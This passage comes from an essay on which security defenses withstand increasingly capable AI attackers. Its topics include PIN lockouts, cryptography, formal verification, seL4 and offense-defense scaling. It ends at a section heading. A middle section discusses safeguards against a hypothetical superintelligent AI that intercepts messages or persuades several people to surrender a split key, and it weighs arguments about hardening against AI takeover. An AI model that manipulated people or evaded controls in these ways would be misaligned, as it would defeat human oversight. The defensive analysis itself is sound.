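# Defenses That Hold Against Any AI Attacker and Defenses That an Abler AI Can Outpace

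## What separates the two kinds of defense

A defense is anything that lowers an attacker's chance of reaching a target. In computing it may be a password, or a program that scans files for known malicious code. In biology it may be a locked freezer, or a supplier who checks customers before shipping them anything dangerous. Some defenses work about as well against a brilliant attacker as against a clumsy one. Others work because most attackers are slow, unskilled or easy to recognize, so they become less effective as attackers improve. AI makes this difference matter in practice, because AI systems can give skill and speed to people who lack them, and can carry out attacks themselves.

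### A PIN, a lock and a guard

A phone that opens with a four-digit PIN has 10,000 possible PINs. If it allows unlimited tries, anyone can open it by entering them all, and a machine can do this for them. In *This PIN Can Be Easily Guessed*, Markert, Bailey and colleagues (2020) had to enter every PIN on an iPhone to find out which ones Apple warns its customers against. They did this on the set-up screen, where the phone doesn't limit tries, and it took about nine hours with a hobbyist's computer and a camera.

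A hardware lock can disable a phone after ten wrong tries, as Apple's did in the versions the study covers. Typing faster then doesn't help the attacker, and if the owner picked a four-digit PIN at random, ten tries succeed once in a thousand cases. But owners favor birthdays, patterns and 1234. Markert and colleagues collected PINs from 1,220 people and simulated an attacker who tries the most popular ones first. Within ten guesses, the attacker opened 4.6% of the four-digit PINs. An attacker who knew exactly how often each PIN occurred in the sample would have opened about 8%, so better information about people's habits helps a little.

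If the lock is replaced with a guard who compares each visitor's face with a photograph, some impostors can get through. *Passport Officers’ Errors in Face Matching* (White, Kemp and colleagues, 2014) tested thirty officers at the Sydney passport office on people who stood in front of them, and the officers accepted 14% of the photos that showed somebody else. The impostors were weak, because the researchers picked each look-alike from a group of only 17 students of the same sex. They note that a real impostor would look for a closer match or alter his appearance.

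Better forgeries fool people more often. In *Face morphing attacks*, Kramer, Mireku and colleagues (2019) blended the faces of two people into one photo and retouched it to remove the traces of blending. Volunteers who had to pick the blend out of a pair chose correctly 51% of the time, about the rate expected by chance, compared with 89% in an earlier study that used cruder blends. In *AI-generated images of familiar faces are indistinguishable from real photographs* (Kramer, Jones and colleagues, 2025), ChatGPT did most of the work of producing portraits of invented people, and viewers recognized them as computer-generated only about 20% of the time. These studies set different tasks, so their results can't be compared directly. Only the Sydney study tested professionals, but they may be no harder to fool, since its officers scored no better than the general public on a standard face-matching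 test.

### The test

An attacker's capability, *c*, covers its skill, knowledge, speed and number of attempts, and *p(c)* is the chance that an attack by an attacker with capability *c* succeeds. A capability-robust defense keeps *p(c)* below a small bound ε for every *c*, as long as its assumptions hold. For a capability-sensitive defense, *p(c)* rises toward 1 as *c* grows.

An attacker who makes *n* different guesses at a random PIN succeeds with probability *p* = *n*/10,000. The phone locks after ten guesses, which limits *p* to 0.001. For the guard, suppose that each impostor gets through with chance *q* and that the tries are independent. Then *p* = 1 − (1 − *q*)ⁿ, and with the Sydney figure of 14%, ten tries succeed about 78% of the time. In practice, a guard who detains the first impostor he catches allows few second tries, so arrests limit *n* roughly as the phone's lock does. But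 arrests don't stop *q* from rising as forgeries improve.

An assumption, here, is a condition outside the defense that its protection depends on. The locked phone assumes that the counter works. Markert and colleagues state that assumption openly, and mention in a footnote that tools from two companies, Cellebrite and GrayShift, exploit flaws to try to lift the limit. The test therefore needs a second term, δ(*c*), which is the chance that an attacker of capability *c* finds an assumption false or makes it false. The overall chance of a successful attack is then at most ε + δ(*c*), so a small ε gives little protection if δ rises with capability.

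Much of the disagreement over particular defenses is about δ. Whether the phone's counter has a flaw doesn't depend on who attacks it, but whether somebody finds the flaw depends on how able the attackers are. A defense with no flaw of the relevant kind will stay safe. If a defense is safe only because nobody has found its flaw yet, its δ grows with *c*, though from outside it looks the same as a defense without a flaw. An attacker who cannot beat the lock may also bypass it by watching the owner type the PIN, so the whole system is only as strong as the easiest route to the target.

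Robustness is a matter of degree, because *c* combines several things and a defense may withstand one but not another. Entering all million six-digit PINs took Markert and colleagues about 30 days with two rigs side by side, compared with nine hours for all the four-digit ones. But the extra digits didn't help protect a locked phone. Ten guesses opened 6.5% of the six-digit PINs, slightly more than of the four-digit ones, though the difference could be chance. People who must choose six digits tend to fall back on 123456, so a longer PIN takes more attempts to guess exhaustively but doesn't help against an attacker who knows what people choose. The phone's lock stops any number of attempts, though someone may still find a new way to reset its counter.

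### Friction, barriers and patches

A defense that works by friction makes an attack tedious or expensive without ruling it out, while a barrier rules out a whole kind of attack as long as its assumptions hold. In 2020, Apple's phones had a barrier to PIN guessing because they stopped accepting guesses after ten. Android phones used friction, allowing more guesses but lengthening the waits between them, so that 100 guesses took just under eleven hours and 200 took 67 days. An attacker could make 100 guesses overnight, enough to find 16.2% of four-digit PINs.

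The phone itself enforces the delay in Android's friction, so a cleverer or faster attacker waits just as long. Most friction in computer security instead requires skilled labor from the attacker, which AI makes cheap. For this reason, Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview’s cybersecurity capabilities*, a report from the AI company Anthropic, expect protections whose strength comes "primarily from friction rather than hard barriers" to weaken against attackers who use models like Mythos Preview.

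A zero-day is a software flaw that the software's maintainers do not know about. An N-day is a publicly known flaw for which they have released a patch, a corrected version of the code, but which remains open on machines that have not installed it. The patch gap is the time between a patch's release and its installation on a given machine. During the gap, attackers can find the flaw by comparing the old code with the new. Carlini and colleagues call the patch "a roadmap to the bug" and say that turning one into a usable attack used to take a skilled researcher days to weeks.

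An installed patch closes its flaw against every attacker. Routine patching, however, protects only as long as installers are faster than attackers, and installers have good reasons to be slow. Ee and Kraprayoon (2026), in *Beyond Glasswing*, point out that developers must test each fix for conflicts and that administrators must test it again while keeping their systems running. In 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike disrupted airports around the world. Ee and Kraprayoon also say that AI has so far sped up finding flaws more than fixing them.

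### An early form of the idea

Cryptographers have used a version of this test for well over a century. In 1883 August Kerckhoffs published six principles for military ciphers. The second, as translated in *Kerckhoffs' Principle* (Petitcolas, 2023), is that the system "must not require secrecy and can be stolen by the enemy without causing trouble". Only the key, a short secret that its holders can change at will, has to stay hidden. Claude Shannon, who later developed the mathematical theory of cryptography, put it as "the enemy knows the system".

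In the notation above, Kerckhoffs set one component of *c*, knowledge of the design, to its maximum and required *p* to stay small anyway. Markert and colleagues follow the same logic when they give their simulated attacker Apple's list of discouraged PINs, because anyone with a sample phone could extract the list, as they had. Petitcolas draws a broader rule that any security system should keep its secrets few and easy to replace, because each is a place where the system can break.

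Much of the world still depends on the opposite practice, security through obscurity. Ee and Kraprayoon write that hospitals, utilities and port authorities chronically underinvest in security and have got by because human attackers were scarce. That protection disappears once attackers are plentiful, even if none of them is especially clever.

### Where the usual examples go, for now

Discussions of AI risk tend to put the same few defenses in each category. The table provisionally uses the same grouping and adds the main assumption behind each defense.

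| Defense | Usual side | What it assumes |
|---|---|---|
| Physical barriers (walls, locked rooms, respirators) | Robust | The material is sound and people use it properly |
| Cryptography | Robust | The underlying mathematical problem stays hard, the program has no errors, the key stays secret |
| Formal verification (a machine-checked proof that a program meets a written specification) | Robust | The specification covers what matters, and the hardware behaves |
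| Air gap (no network connection to the outside) | Robust | Nobody carries anything harmful across |
| Supply control (a restriction on materials, equipment or services that an attack needs) | Robust | Every supplier takes part, and the attacker has no substitute |
| Detection signatures (stored patterns of known attacks) | Sensitive | The next attack resembles earlier ones |
| Human review | Sensitive | The reviewer can tell real from fake |

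New evidence will change where some of these defenses belong. Carlini and colleagues report weaknesses in widely used cryptography libraries, all of them in the programs rather than the mathematics. They also found a flaw in a program written in a memory-safe language, which rules out a common class of memory bugs. Such languages let programmers switch off the protection for code that must deal directly with hardware, and the flaw was in that code. The model found the flaw but could not build a working attack from it. In both cases the guarantee held where it applied, but it did not cover the whole system. Supply controls, which are on the robust side of the table, have a similar weakness because they rely on suppliers to vet customers. Like a guard checking documents, this vetting belongs on the sensitive side.

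### Why a delay raises the question

One proposal for slowing AI development is a compute cap, a legal limit on the computation that anyone may use to train an AI model. A cap gains time but does not stop AI from becoming more capable, because training methods improve and the same computation produces a more capable model each year. Suppose better methods halve the computation needed for a given ability every year. To keep that ability out of reach, a cap that starts at *C* must then fall to *C*/2ᵗ after *t* years, which is 1/32 of its original value after five years and about a thousandth after ten. Each cut extends the law to smaller and more numerous computers, and at some point enforcement may fail.

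AI policy researcher Helen Toner makes the underlying argument in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*. She argues against the hope of keeping dangerous models away from terrorists indefinitely, and does not discuss caps. She distinguishes policies aimed at the frontier, meaning the most capable model of the day, from policies aimed at a fixed level of capability, such as the ability to help a novice attack a power grid. The frontier grows more expensive to train, while a fixed capability may cost a fortune when a company first reaches it and then rapidly becomes cheaper. She writes that a capability that first needed a world-class computing cluster can often run on a laptop's gaming chip only a couple of years later. She compares this to a world where the amount of uranium needed for a bomb keeps shrinking, until inspectors must watch anyone who owns a large enough plot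 of land.

Controls on the frontier seem more workable to her, because the clusters that train frontier models may hold hundreds of thousands of chips and are hard to hide. A compute cap would begin as a control on the frontier, but as the cap fell it would become a control on computing below the frontier, which is harder.

However long a cap lasts, the defenses built under it will have to face the attackers who come after it. If a detector stops 99 attacks in 100 during the cap, the result measures its *p* at the capability the cap allows but is weak evidence of its *p* at the next level. Some people reply that defenders will always have better models than attackers and can use them to keep detectors current. Toner accepts this for some cases and treats it as one part of a strategy. A cap weakens the reply somewhat because it holds back the best models while the cheap ones catch up.

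Her own proposal is for society to prepare during what she calls an adaptation buffer, the limited time between the first demonstration of a dangerous capability and its wide availability. Earlier forecasts of a capability and modest measures to delay its spread would lengthen this buffer. Her suggested preparations include screening orders for synthetic DNA, stockpiling protective equipment, and building the newest models into defensive software before attackers can get them. She offers the list as a non-expert's sketch and does not sort it by how well each item would hold up against abler attackers. That difference matters because a respirator filters particles regardless of who designed the germ, while screening works only if the screener recognizes a dangerous order.

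The buffer may be short. Ee and Kraprayoon put open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, about eight months behind the frontier. Schneier on Security's *Mythos and Cybersecurity* (2026) reports that the security company Aisle replicated many of Anthropic's published examples with smaller, cheaper public models. That is weaker evidence than it sounds, because Anthropic had already described those flaws, and a known flaw is easier to find. Toner herself warns that a new technique could suddenly make models already in circulation much better at hacking. She is also much less hopeful about adaptation when the danger is the AI system itself rather than a person using it.

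Ee and Kraprayoon cite China's response to Covid-19 as an example of a wasted buffer. Lockdowns eliminated the virus inside the country, and people traveled freely there for two years. But its vaccines were less potent than the Western mRNA ones, and many elderly people did not take them. When the restrictions ended, a wave of deaths followed.

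## Theory: what mathematics and physics can guarantee

Mathematics supports some defenses much more firmly than others. One cipher keeps a message secret even from an attacker with unlimited computing power. The ciphers on phones and in banks keep messages secret only from attackers who can't do an enormous amount of computation. A proof about a program rules out errors in the program, but not faults in the machine that runs it.

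### The one-time pad

To encrypt an *n*-bit message with a one-time pad, the sender picks a key of *n* random bits. She compares the message and key bit by bit, writing 0 where they agree and 1 where they differ. The result is the ciphertext, which she can send over a public channel. A receiver with the same key recovers the message by comparing the ciphertext with the key in the same way. In symbols, *c* = *m* ⊕ *k* and *m* = *c* ⊕ *k*, where *m* is the message, *k* is the key, *c* is the ciphertext and ⊕ is the comparison.

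Suppose an attacker intercepts *c*. For any message *m*′ of the same length, exactly one key produces *c*, namely *k*′ = *m*′ ⊕ *c*. Because the sender picked her key at random, each key had the same chance, 2⁻ⁿ. The chance of seeing *c* is therefore 2⁻ⁿ whatever she wrote, and Bayes' rule gives

P(*m* | *c*) = P(*c* | *m*) · P(*m*) / P(*c*) = 2⁻ⁿ · P(*m*) / 2⁻ⁿ = P(*m*).

An attacker who intercepts a message encrypted with a one-time pad learns nothing about it except its length. Trying every key produces every possible message of that length, including "attack at dawn" and "retreat at six", and nothing in the results shows which one was sent.

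Shannon, in *Communication Theory of Secrecy Systems* (1949), called this perfect secrecy and showed that any cipher with it needs a key at least as long as the message. If there were fewer keys than possible messages, decrypting *c* under every key would miss some messages, and the attacker could rule those out.

The one-time pad's keys are hard to handle. Two offices that exchange a gigabyte a day need 365 gigabytes of random key a year, which someone has to carry between them and guard at both ends. If they use a key twice, an attacker can combine the two ciphertexts to cancel it out, since *c*₁ ⊕ *c*₂ = *m*₁ ⊕ *m*₂, and this often reveals both messages. The pad also protects only secrecy, so an attacker who knows where the amount appears in a payment order can flip bits there and change the sum without learning the key.

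A more intelligent attacker learns nothing more from the ciphertext of a one-time pad, but may be better at attacking the random number generator, the courier or the drive that stores the key. In the notation ε + δ(*c*), the pad makes ε as small as possible, while δ(*c*) depends on how people handle the keys.

### Ciphers that rest on the amount of work

Everyday encryption uses one short key, often 128 bits, for any number of messages, so by Shannon's argument it can't have perfect secrecy. The university text *Shannon’s Theory of Secrecy Systems* explains the unicity distance, the amount of ciphertext needed to single out one key. For English text and a 128-bit key, that is a few dozen letters. An attacker with unlimited computing power could try every key and keep the one that gave readable English.

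A practical cipher protects a message because breaking the cipher takes so much work. The textbook *Cryptography* defines a cipher as computationally secure if the best method of breaking it needs at least *N* operations, where *N* is very large. Nobody can prove this of any known practical cipher, because a proof would have to cover every method anyone might invent. Cryptographers rely instead on many years of failed attempts to break these ciphers.

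The table shows how long an attacker would take to go through every 128-bit key.

| Attacker | Steps needed | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Tries 10¹⁸ keys a second | 2¹²⁸, or about 3.4 × 10³⁸ | About 10¹³ years |
| Tries keys a million times faster | 2¹²⁸ | About 10 million years |
| Has the original speed and a method that cuts the work to 2⁶⁴ | 2⁶⁴, or about 1.8 × 10¹⁹ | 18 seconds |

A million times more hardware wouldn't break the cipher, but a new method of attack might. Quantum computers, which use quantum physics to do some calculations much faster, could run a known method that cuts the work from 2¹²⁸ steps to about 2⁶⁴. Those steps must run one after another, so a single quantum computer doing a billion steps a second would still need more than 400 years. A 256-bit key raises the work back to 2¹²⁸ steps. Nobody has built a quantum computer that could run the method at this scale.

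If a shortcut for ordinary computers exists, more capable attackers are more likely to find it, just as they are more likely to find a flaw in the phone's counter. AI has become much better at the mathematics needed to find such a shortcut.

### What AI has done to ciphers so far

By the end of November 2026, AI had found mathematical weaknesses in ciphers, though none that would let anyone read protected traffic. Carlini and colleagues reported flaws that Claude Mythos Preview found in cryptography libraries, but these were programming errors. In July, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) described flaws that the same model had found in the algorithms themselves.

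HAWK is a digital signature scheme, a method of proving who sent a message, designed to withstand quantum computers. It is a candidate for a standard at NIST, the US standards agency. According to SC Media's *AI model discovers cryptographic weaknesses in HAWK and AES* (2026), an AI model found a previously unknown symmetry in HAWK's mathematics. The resulting attack recovers the secret key of HAWK-256, a version for testing attacks, in about 3 hours and 42 minutes on one 96-core server. No production system uses that version.

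AES, the most widely used cipher for bulk data, scrambles data in ten rounds when the key is 128 bits long. Researchers attack versions with fewer rounds to see how much safety margin the full cipher has. The model made a known attack on seven rounds 200 to 800 times faster, but the attack still needs an impractical amount of data. Even if an 800-fold speedup carried over to all ten rounds, which nobody has shown, the 10¹³-year search would still take more than 10 billion years.

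The November result matters more because it concerns widely used ciphers. Anthropic published four papers on lattice cryptography, which hides secrets in grids of points in many dimensions. One gives a quantum algorithm, found by an unreleased Claude model, for some of the problems behind two NIST standards: ML-KEM, which lets two computers agree on a secret key, and ML-DSA, which signs messages. Both use structured lattices, whose regular pattern makes them efficient. The algorithm runs in quasi-polynomial time, meaning the work grows somewhat faster than a fixed power of the problem's size, but not exponentially. Longer keys would therefore add much less protection against quantum computers than cryptographers had believed.

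At the key sizes in use, the new method is far worse than the old ones. In *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), the Cryptography Incident Review Group (CIRG), a panel of cryptographers, describes the method's scale as "galactic". Martin (2026), in *AI ‘encryption-breaking’ discovery is not a threat, cryptographers say*, reports the panel's estimate that it would take far more than 2¹⁰⁰⁰ operations, even against the lowest security levels. Reviewers told NPR, for *Anthropic has found a theoretical way to crack advanced encryption* (2026), that a quantum computer running the method would need more atoms than the observable universe contains.

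An AI result has therefore affected a hardness assumption in use, that structured lattice problems become exponentially harder for quantum computers as the problems grow. For some of those problems, the assumption now looks false. The narrower assumption that nobody can break ML-KEM at today's sizes still stands. Anthropic reported no gain for ordinary computers or against unstructured lattices, which lack the regular pattern. According to The Block's *'A complete nothingburger'* (2026), the company now has less long-term confidence in structured lattices and more in unstructured ones.

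Martin reports that ML-KEM protects about 70% of the browser traffic that reaches Cloudflare, a large network company. Computers usually pair it with an older algorithm, so an attacker must break both, but a large quantum computer would break the older one and leave only ML-KEM. Attackers can also record traffic now and wait for a better method, so a cipher has to withstand future attackers too. The panel expects improvements to the attack soon, but doesn't know whether they will make real keys easier to break. It recommends combining schemes with different mathematical foundations and building systems that can replace a scheme quickly.

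Nobody has broken RSA, an older encryption method that protects much of the internet. Metz's *AI has not cracked encryption yet, but it is getting closer* confirms this and traces how rumors to the contrary spread over a weekend before Anthropic's release. Cryptographers have long known that a large quantum computer would break RSA. Infosecurity Magazine's *Experts Urge Firms to Continue PQC Transition Amid Anthropic Rumors* describes a paper of 23 November in which AI-assisted optimization made that quantum attack more efficient. The attack may therefore become possible sooner, but the paper doesn't affect the assumption that ordinary computers can't break RSA.

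AI has had more success against the schemes that people build on hard problems. In *AI Grinding for Fun and Cryptanalysis*, Naskrecki (2026) set AI agents to propose and test attacks, then checked the results himself. Eight published constructions failed at their stated settings or claims. One was a commitment scheme, which should bind people to a choice before they reveal it, but it let them reveal any choice they liked. Another was an electronic voting protocol that failed to stop voters from proving to a buyer how they voted. Each failure, Naskrecki writes, occurred "one level above its supporting assumption". The agents found no attack on three other targets. Naskrecki doesn't claim to have broken a system in wide use, but the results suggest that able attackers will look first at the scheme built around a hard problem.

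### What a proof about a program covers

Formal verification guards against errors in programs. The following program checks a four-digit PIN.

```
match(entered, stored):
    for i = 1 to 4:
        if entered[i] ≠ stored[i]: return false
    return true
```

Its specification could be that, for every pair of four-digit codes, `match` returns true if and only if the codes agree in all four places. The proof is short. If the program returns false, it has just found a place where the codes differ. If it returns true, it has completed four passes without finding one, so the codes agree. It always stops, because it makes at most four passes. This proof covers all 100 million pairs of codes without running the program on any of them. For sixteen-digit codes there would be 10³² pairs, too many to test, but the same argument would work. In practice, a program called a proof checker confirms each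 step.

The proof guarantees only that the program meets its specification. If the programmer had written "returns true if the codes agree" and left out "only if", a program that always returned true would satisfy the specification, and the phone would open for everyone. Even the correct specification doesn't limit the number of guesses, so a phone that allowed unlimited guesses would also satisfy it.

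The proof also leaves out time. The program stops at the first wrong digit, so it answers sooner when the first digit is wrong than when the third is. An attacker who can measure the difference starts with 0000, works out which digit was wrong, raises it by one and tries again. This finds any PIN in at most 37 guesses. If the phone locks after ten guesses, the attack still works on 715 of the 10,000 possible PINs, or about 7%, compared with 0.1% for an attacker who can't measure the time. The theorem about `match` is still true. A safer program would always compare all four digits, but whether that takes the same time in every case depends on the processor.

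Errors can also come from the hardware, the compiler that translates the program into machine code, or the proof checker. Another program on the phone might read the stored PIN from memory. The kernel, the core of the operating system, is responsible for preventing this because it controls what every other program can access.

### seL4 and its assumptions

The best-known verified kernel is seL4. Klein, Andronick and colleagues reported the first proof in *seL4* in 2009. The kernel was small then, with 8,700 lines of C and 600 lines of assembler, which is code that works directly on the processor. The proof shows that the C code does what the specification describes and nothing more. Later proofs extend this result to the machine code on some processors, so nobody has to trust the compiler on those processors. They also show that, in suitable configurations, one program cannot change another's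 data, block its access to resources or read its secrets without permission.

seL4's *What the Proofs Assume* lists what all this depends on. The last column of the table gives the most direct way for an attacker to exploit each gap.

| Assumption | What the proof does not cover | Attacker's way in |
|---|---|---|
| The assembler code is correct | About 340 lines on ARM processors | Find an error in it |
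| The boot code starts the kernel correctly | About 1,200 lines | Find an error in it |
| The hardware works as the model predicts | Processor, caches, operating conditions | Tamper with the chip, or push it outside its operating range |
| No device overwrites the kernel | Devices that write to memory directly | Take over the unverified driver of such a device |
| Memory behaves in a standard way while the kernel runs | Conditions that the developers drew up by hand | Find a condition they missed |
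| The model includes every channel through which secrets can leak | Timing, among others | Measure how long operations take |

The developers acknowledge that the assumption about leaks is false, so their proof of confidentiality holds only for the channels in the model. They worry less about the proof checker, which they chose because only a small part of its code has to be trusted. They advise anyone who doubts the proofs to look at the assumptions instead.

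The seL4 developers' own count of defects supports that advice. They report that nobody has found a functional error in about 10,000 lines of verified code since 2009, while they have found small defects in every class of unverified code, including the boot code, and in the assumptions about hardware. Unverified versions of the kernel, such as one for several processors at once, have had defects too. The count is self-reported and can't rule out undiscovered errors, but the known errors are all outside what the proofs cover. The developers still run hundreds of tests for every change, partly to check that the specification describes what they meant.

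### AI as a writer of proofs

Finding a proof can be very hard, but checking one is easy. *Provably safe systems* (Tegmark and Omohundro, 2023) mentions a checker for the proof language MetaMath that takes only 300 lines of Python. It therefore doesn't matter who wrote a proof or why. Even an untrustworthy AI can supply one, because the checker will reject it if it is wrong.

AI systems have quickly become better at proving theorems. Tegmark and Omohundro report that an OpenAI system proved 56.5% of MetaMath theorems in 2020 and a Meta system 82.6% in 2022. By late 2026, AI systems were solving much harder problems. Metz reports that in September an unreleased OpenAI system solved a problem that had resisted mathematicians for decades and carried a million-dollar prize, and that Google researchers used AI to prove the protocol of the messaging app Signal secure. A proof about the protocol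 doesn't by itself show that the app on a given phone follows it.

Anthropic's lattice papers show that the difficulty has moved from checking proofs to checking that the formal statements match what was intended. The company published its proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check mathematical reasoning, and Lean confirms that they prove the formal statements. But Martin reports that only AI models had compared those statements with the claims in the papers, and that no human mathematician had independently checked the proofs. Lean would accept a correct proof of a slightly wrong statement. The PIN program's missing "only if" was the same problem on a smaller scale. AI that writes proofs faster doesn't solve it, because someone still has to decide what the program should do.

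### Do these limits bind a superintelligence?

In a 2025 report, Michael Vermeer and Chad Heitzenrater of the think tank RAND hypothesize that reliable safeguards against a superintelligence are feasible. They argue that even a superintelligence would face limits in computation, information theory and the manipulation of the physical world, and they want engineers to build defenses on those limits. They summarize the report in *Can Humans Devise Practical Safeguards That Are Reliable Against an Artificial Superintelligent Agent?*

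An ordinary computer must use a minimum amount of energy each time it erases a bit. Even at the temperature of deep space, counting through all 256-bit keys would take about 3 × 10⁵⁴ joules, more than ten billion times what the sun will emit in its lifetime. Greater intelligence doesn't lower this minimum. However, the calculation doesn't apply to quantum computers or machines that avoid erasing bits, and the limit doesn't protect against a mathematical shortcut for finding the key.

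Vermeer and Heitzenrater illustrate their argument with two people, Alice and Bob, who exchange a message while an AI called AIvan tries to intercept it. As AIvan's abilities grow from finding stored keys to inventing new physics, Alice and Bob move the keys offline, shield their equipment against radio leaks, adopt ciphers that resist quantum computers and finally use a one-time pad. The pad is a barrier, but Vermeer and Heitzenrater describe the overall aim as making attacks take more resources and raising the chance of detection, which is friction.

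They treat people as the other way to get around a cipher, since an AI might persuade someone to hand over the key. They therefore propose requiring several people to approve an action, or splitting a secret among them. Splitting has the same kind of guarantee as the one-time pad. If one person holds a random string *r* and another holds *k* ⊕ *r*, either piece alone reveals nothing about the key *k*, so the attacker must win over both people.

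How much this helps depends on how persuasive the AI is. If it has an independent 20% chance of persuading each of five people, it persuades all five about once in 3,000 attempts. If each chance is 90%, it succeeds 59% of the time. Independence is doubtful, because one well-forged order could convince everyone who sees it. The mathematics guarantees that the attacker has to get past all five people, but it doesn't make any of them harder to fool.

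A critical essay, *Hardening against AI takeover is difficult but we should try*, supports having several people in a chain but objects that human attackers have already defeated many of the safeguards on the list. People were the weak point in most of its examples, so the examples are little evidence against the mathematics. Its other objections are harder to answer. The RAND paper assumes defenders will reassess their security repeatedly, which takes time that fast progress in AI may not allow. Alice and Bob protect one message, whereas a country has to protect power plants, water supplies and weapons, many of them connected to networks. Physical limits apply even to a superintelligence, but it can still take any route that avoids them.

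### Provable systems and their critics

Tegmark and Omohundro want to use proofs for much more than securing a kernel. In their plan, AI systems discover useful algorithms, write them as ordinary code and attach a proof that the code meets a human-controlled specification. Chips run only code that comes with a proof, and drones and DNA synthesizers have similar restrictions. The AI may write the code and the proof, but not the checker. Since even a superintelligence can't prove a false theorem, code that violates the specification can't pass the checker.

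Tegmark and Omohundro also argue that safety requires proof. By Gödel's completeness theorem, a statement that holds in every model of a set of axioms has a proof from those axioms. They conclude that, because computers have finitely many states, any safety property without a proof can be violated in some way, which a powerful AI may well find.

For a digital machine with a complete description, it does follow that such a way exists, but attackers may be unable to find it. A 128-bit cipher has a key that opens it, but an attacker who knows no better method than trying keys will need 10¹³ years. A true statement may likewise have no proof short enough for anyone to write. The argument is weaker still for physical systems. The axioms describe the world incompletely, so they may allow failures that could never happen and leave out real ones.

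*Limitations on formal verification for AI safety* illustrates this last point with the Perseverance rover, which landed on Mars in 2021. Before the landing, engineers used a verification tool to show that the rover's software would not fail because of internal errors. The guarantee didn't cover the landing itself or a defective transistor in the computer. About half of all Mars missions have failed, and the essay attributes about 20% of the risk to software, so perfect software would cut the failure rate from about 50% to about 40%.

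Proving that a DNA sequence is harmless would be far harder, the essay argues, because it would require simulating years of a virus's activity in a human body. One of the most advanced cell simulations of 2022 covered 20 minutes in the life of a single minimal cell, and a body has an estimated 36 trillion cells. The speaker in the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated* also considers such proofs far beyond current science, although he broadly supports using AI to write verified software.

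A commenter on the essay replied that it attacks a stronger claim than the proposals make. This is partly fair, because the proposals include narrower goals, such as a computer that nobody can log into without the right credentials, or a synthesizer that can't produce certain known pathogens. But Tegmark and Omohundro also make the broad claim when they write of AI that would design biological molecules only if these were "provably safe for humans". The critics are right about that kind of proof, but narrower proofs are feasible, as seL4 demonstrates for software.

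A synthesizer that rejects every sequence on a list is a narrow case, since it compares strings much as the PIN program does. Engineers could prove that it never misses a listed sequence. But an abler attacker would look for a harmful sequence that isn't on the list, and only biologists can judge how complete the list is. The proof keeps ε small for listed sequences, while δ rises with the attacker's knowledge of biology.

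The buyer of such a machine also has to know that it matches the one in the proof. The critical essay argues that this would take intensive and continuous inspection, down to the wiring. Tegmark and Omohundro recognize part of the problem. They mention an attack in which a hidden capacitor on a chip gradually charges and then opens a back door, and they list provable tamper detection among the problems still to solve. Until someone solves that problem, the guarantee depends on inspectors, and a capable attacker may be able to deceive them.

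## Theory: how attack and defense grow with effort and skill

Few defenses are proven to hold against any attacker. Most work only as well as the effort and skill behind them, and AI adds to the effort and skill of both attackers and defenders. Even if it adds equally to both, the balance between them can shift.

### When both sides invest more

Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019), in *How does the offense-defense balance scale?*, modeled what happens when both sides of a conflict increase their investment in proportion. In their models of a land invasion and of a search for software flaws, this growth helps the attacker while investment is low and the defender once it is high.

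In the land model's illustrative example, an attacker can strike at any of ten points on a border. Each point has room for one unit of troops, and the attacker needs twice the defender's force to break through. The defender doesn't know where the attack will come, so it spreads out evenly, while the attacker concentrates. If each side has one unit, the defender has a tenth of a unit at each point. The attacker sends everything to one point, loses 0.2 units and gets 0.8 across. With two or three units on each side, 1.2 get across, and with four, 0.8. With five, none do, because the defender has half a unit at every point and the attacker can bring only one unit to each.

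Garfinkel and Dafoe name four conditions that together produce this pattern. The defender must win at any point it covers fully, and must be able to cover every point if it spends enough. At some lower level of spending, it must leave gaps that let the attacker through. The overall result must depend on the results at each point, so that an attacker who fails at every point fails altogether and one who gets through anywhere gains something.

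Full coverage isn't always possible. Suppose a ship fires one interceptor at each incoming missile, and each interceptor hits 90% of the time. On average, one missile in ten gets through, so ten get through when a hundred are fired. Garfinkel and Dafoe doubt that the ship could ever close every path through the air, since its interceptors would get in one another's way. If so, growth on both sides favors the attacker at every scale. Garfinkel and Dafoe leave phishing (fraudulent messages that trick people into giving access) and attacks with pathogens for later work. Phishing looks more like the missile example than the border example, because a reviewer may catch nine forgeries in ten, but there is no limit to the number of possible forgeries.

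### A program with 100 flaws

Software has something closer to a finite list of flaws. Suppose a program has 100 flaws, the attacker and defender each independently find any given flaw with probability *s*, and the defender fixes every flaw she finds. The probability that the attacker finds a flaw and the defender misses it is *s*(1 − *s*), so on average he has 100·*s*·(1 − *s*) flaws he can use. This is Garfinkel and Dafoe's formula applied to 100 flaws and equal effort on both sides. The numbers below are illustrative and do not describe a real program.

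At *s* = 0.1, each side finds about 10 flaws and only one is found by both, so the attacker has 9 that the defender has missed. This number rises to 25 at *s* = 0.5, then falls to 9 at 0.9 and to about 1 at 0.99. The security researcher Eric Rescorla argued in 2005 that defenders gain little by hunting for flaws, because attackers rarely find the same ones. Garfinkel and Dafoe point out that their model supports his argument when investment is low, but not when it is high.

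The average understates the defender's risk, since an attacker may need only one flaw. At *s* = 0.99 the attacker still has a 63% chance of holding at least one, and at *s* = 0.999 the chance is about 10%.

So far every machine has installed every fix. If only 70% of machines install them, the attacker still has 100·*s*·(1 − *s*) usable flaws on those machines, but on the rest he can use all 100·*s* flaws he finds. The average is 100·*s*·(1 − 0.7*s*) usable flaws per machine.

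| Chance *s* of finding a flaw | 100 flaws, all machines install fixes | 100 flaws, 70% install | 30 flaws, all install | 30 flaws, 70% install |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 9 | 9 | 3 | 3 |
| 0.5 | 25 | 33 | 8 | 10 |
| 0.9 | 9 | 33 | 3 | 10 |
| 0.99 | 1 | 30 | 0.3 | 9 |

Equal skill is no longer enough to protect the defender. However good both sides become, the average number of usable flaws per machine never falls below 30 again. That average combines two very different groups. At *s* = 0.99, an up-to-date machine has about one usable flaw and a neglected one has 99.

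The last two columns show what happens if the developers remove a class of flaws, for example by rewriting the program in a memory-safe language, and 30 flaws remain. Every figure falls by 70%, whatever the attacker's skill. But the columns assume that all machines run the new program, including those that skip later fixes. If the neglected 30% of machines keep the old program, the average at *s* = 0.9 is 29, only slightly below the 33 when every machine runs the old one. Someone still has to switch each machine to the new program, though doing that once is easier than keeping up with every fix.

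### What the model leaves out

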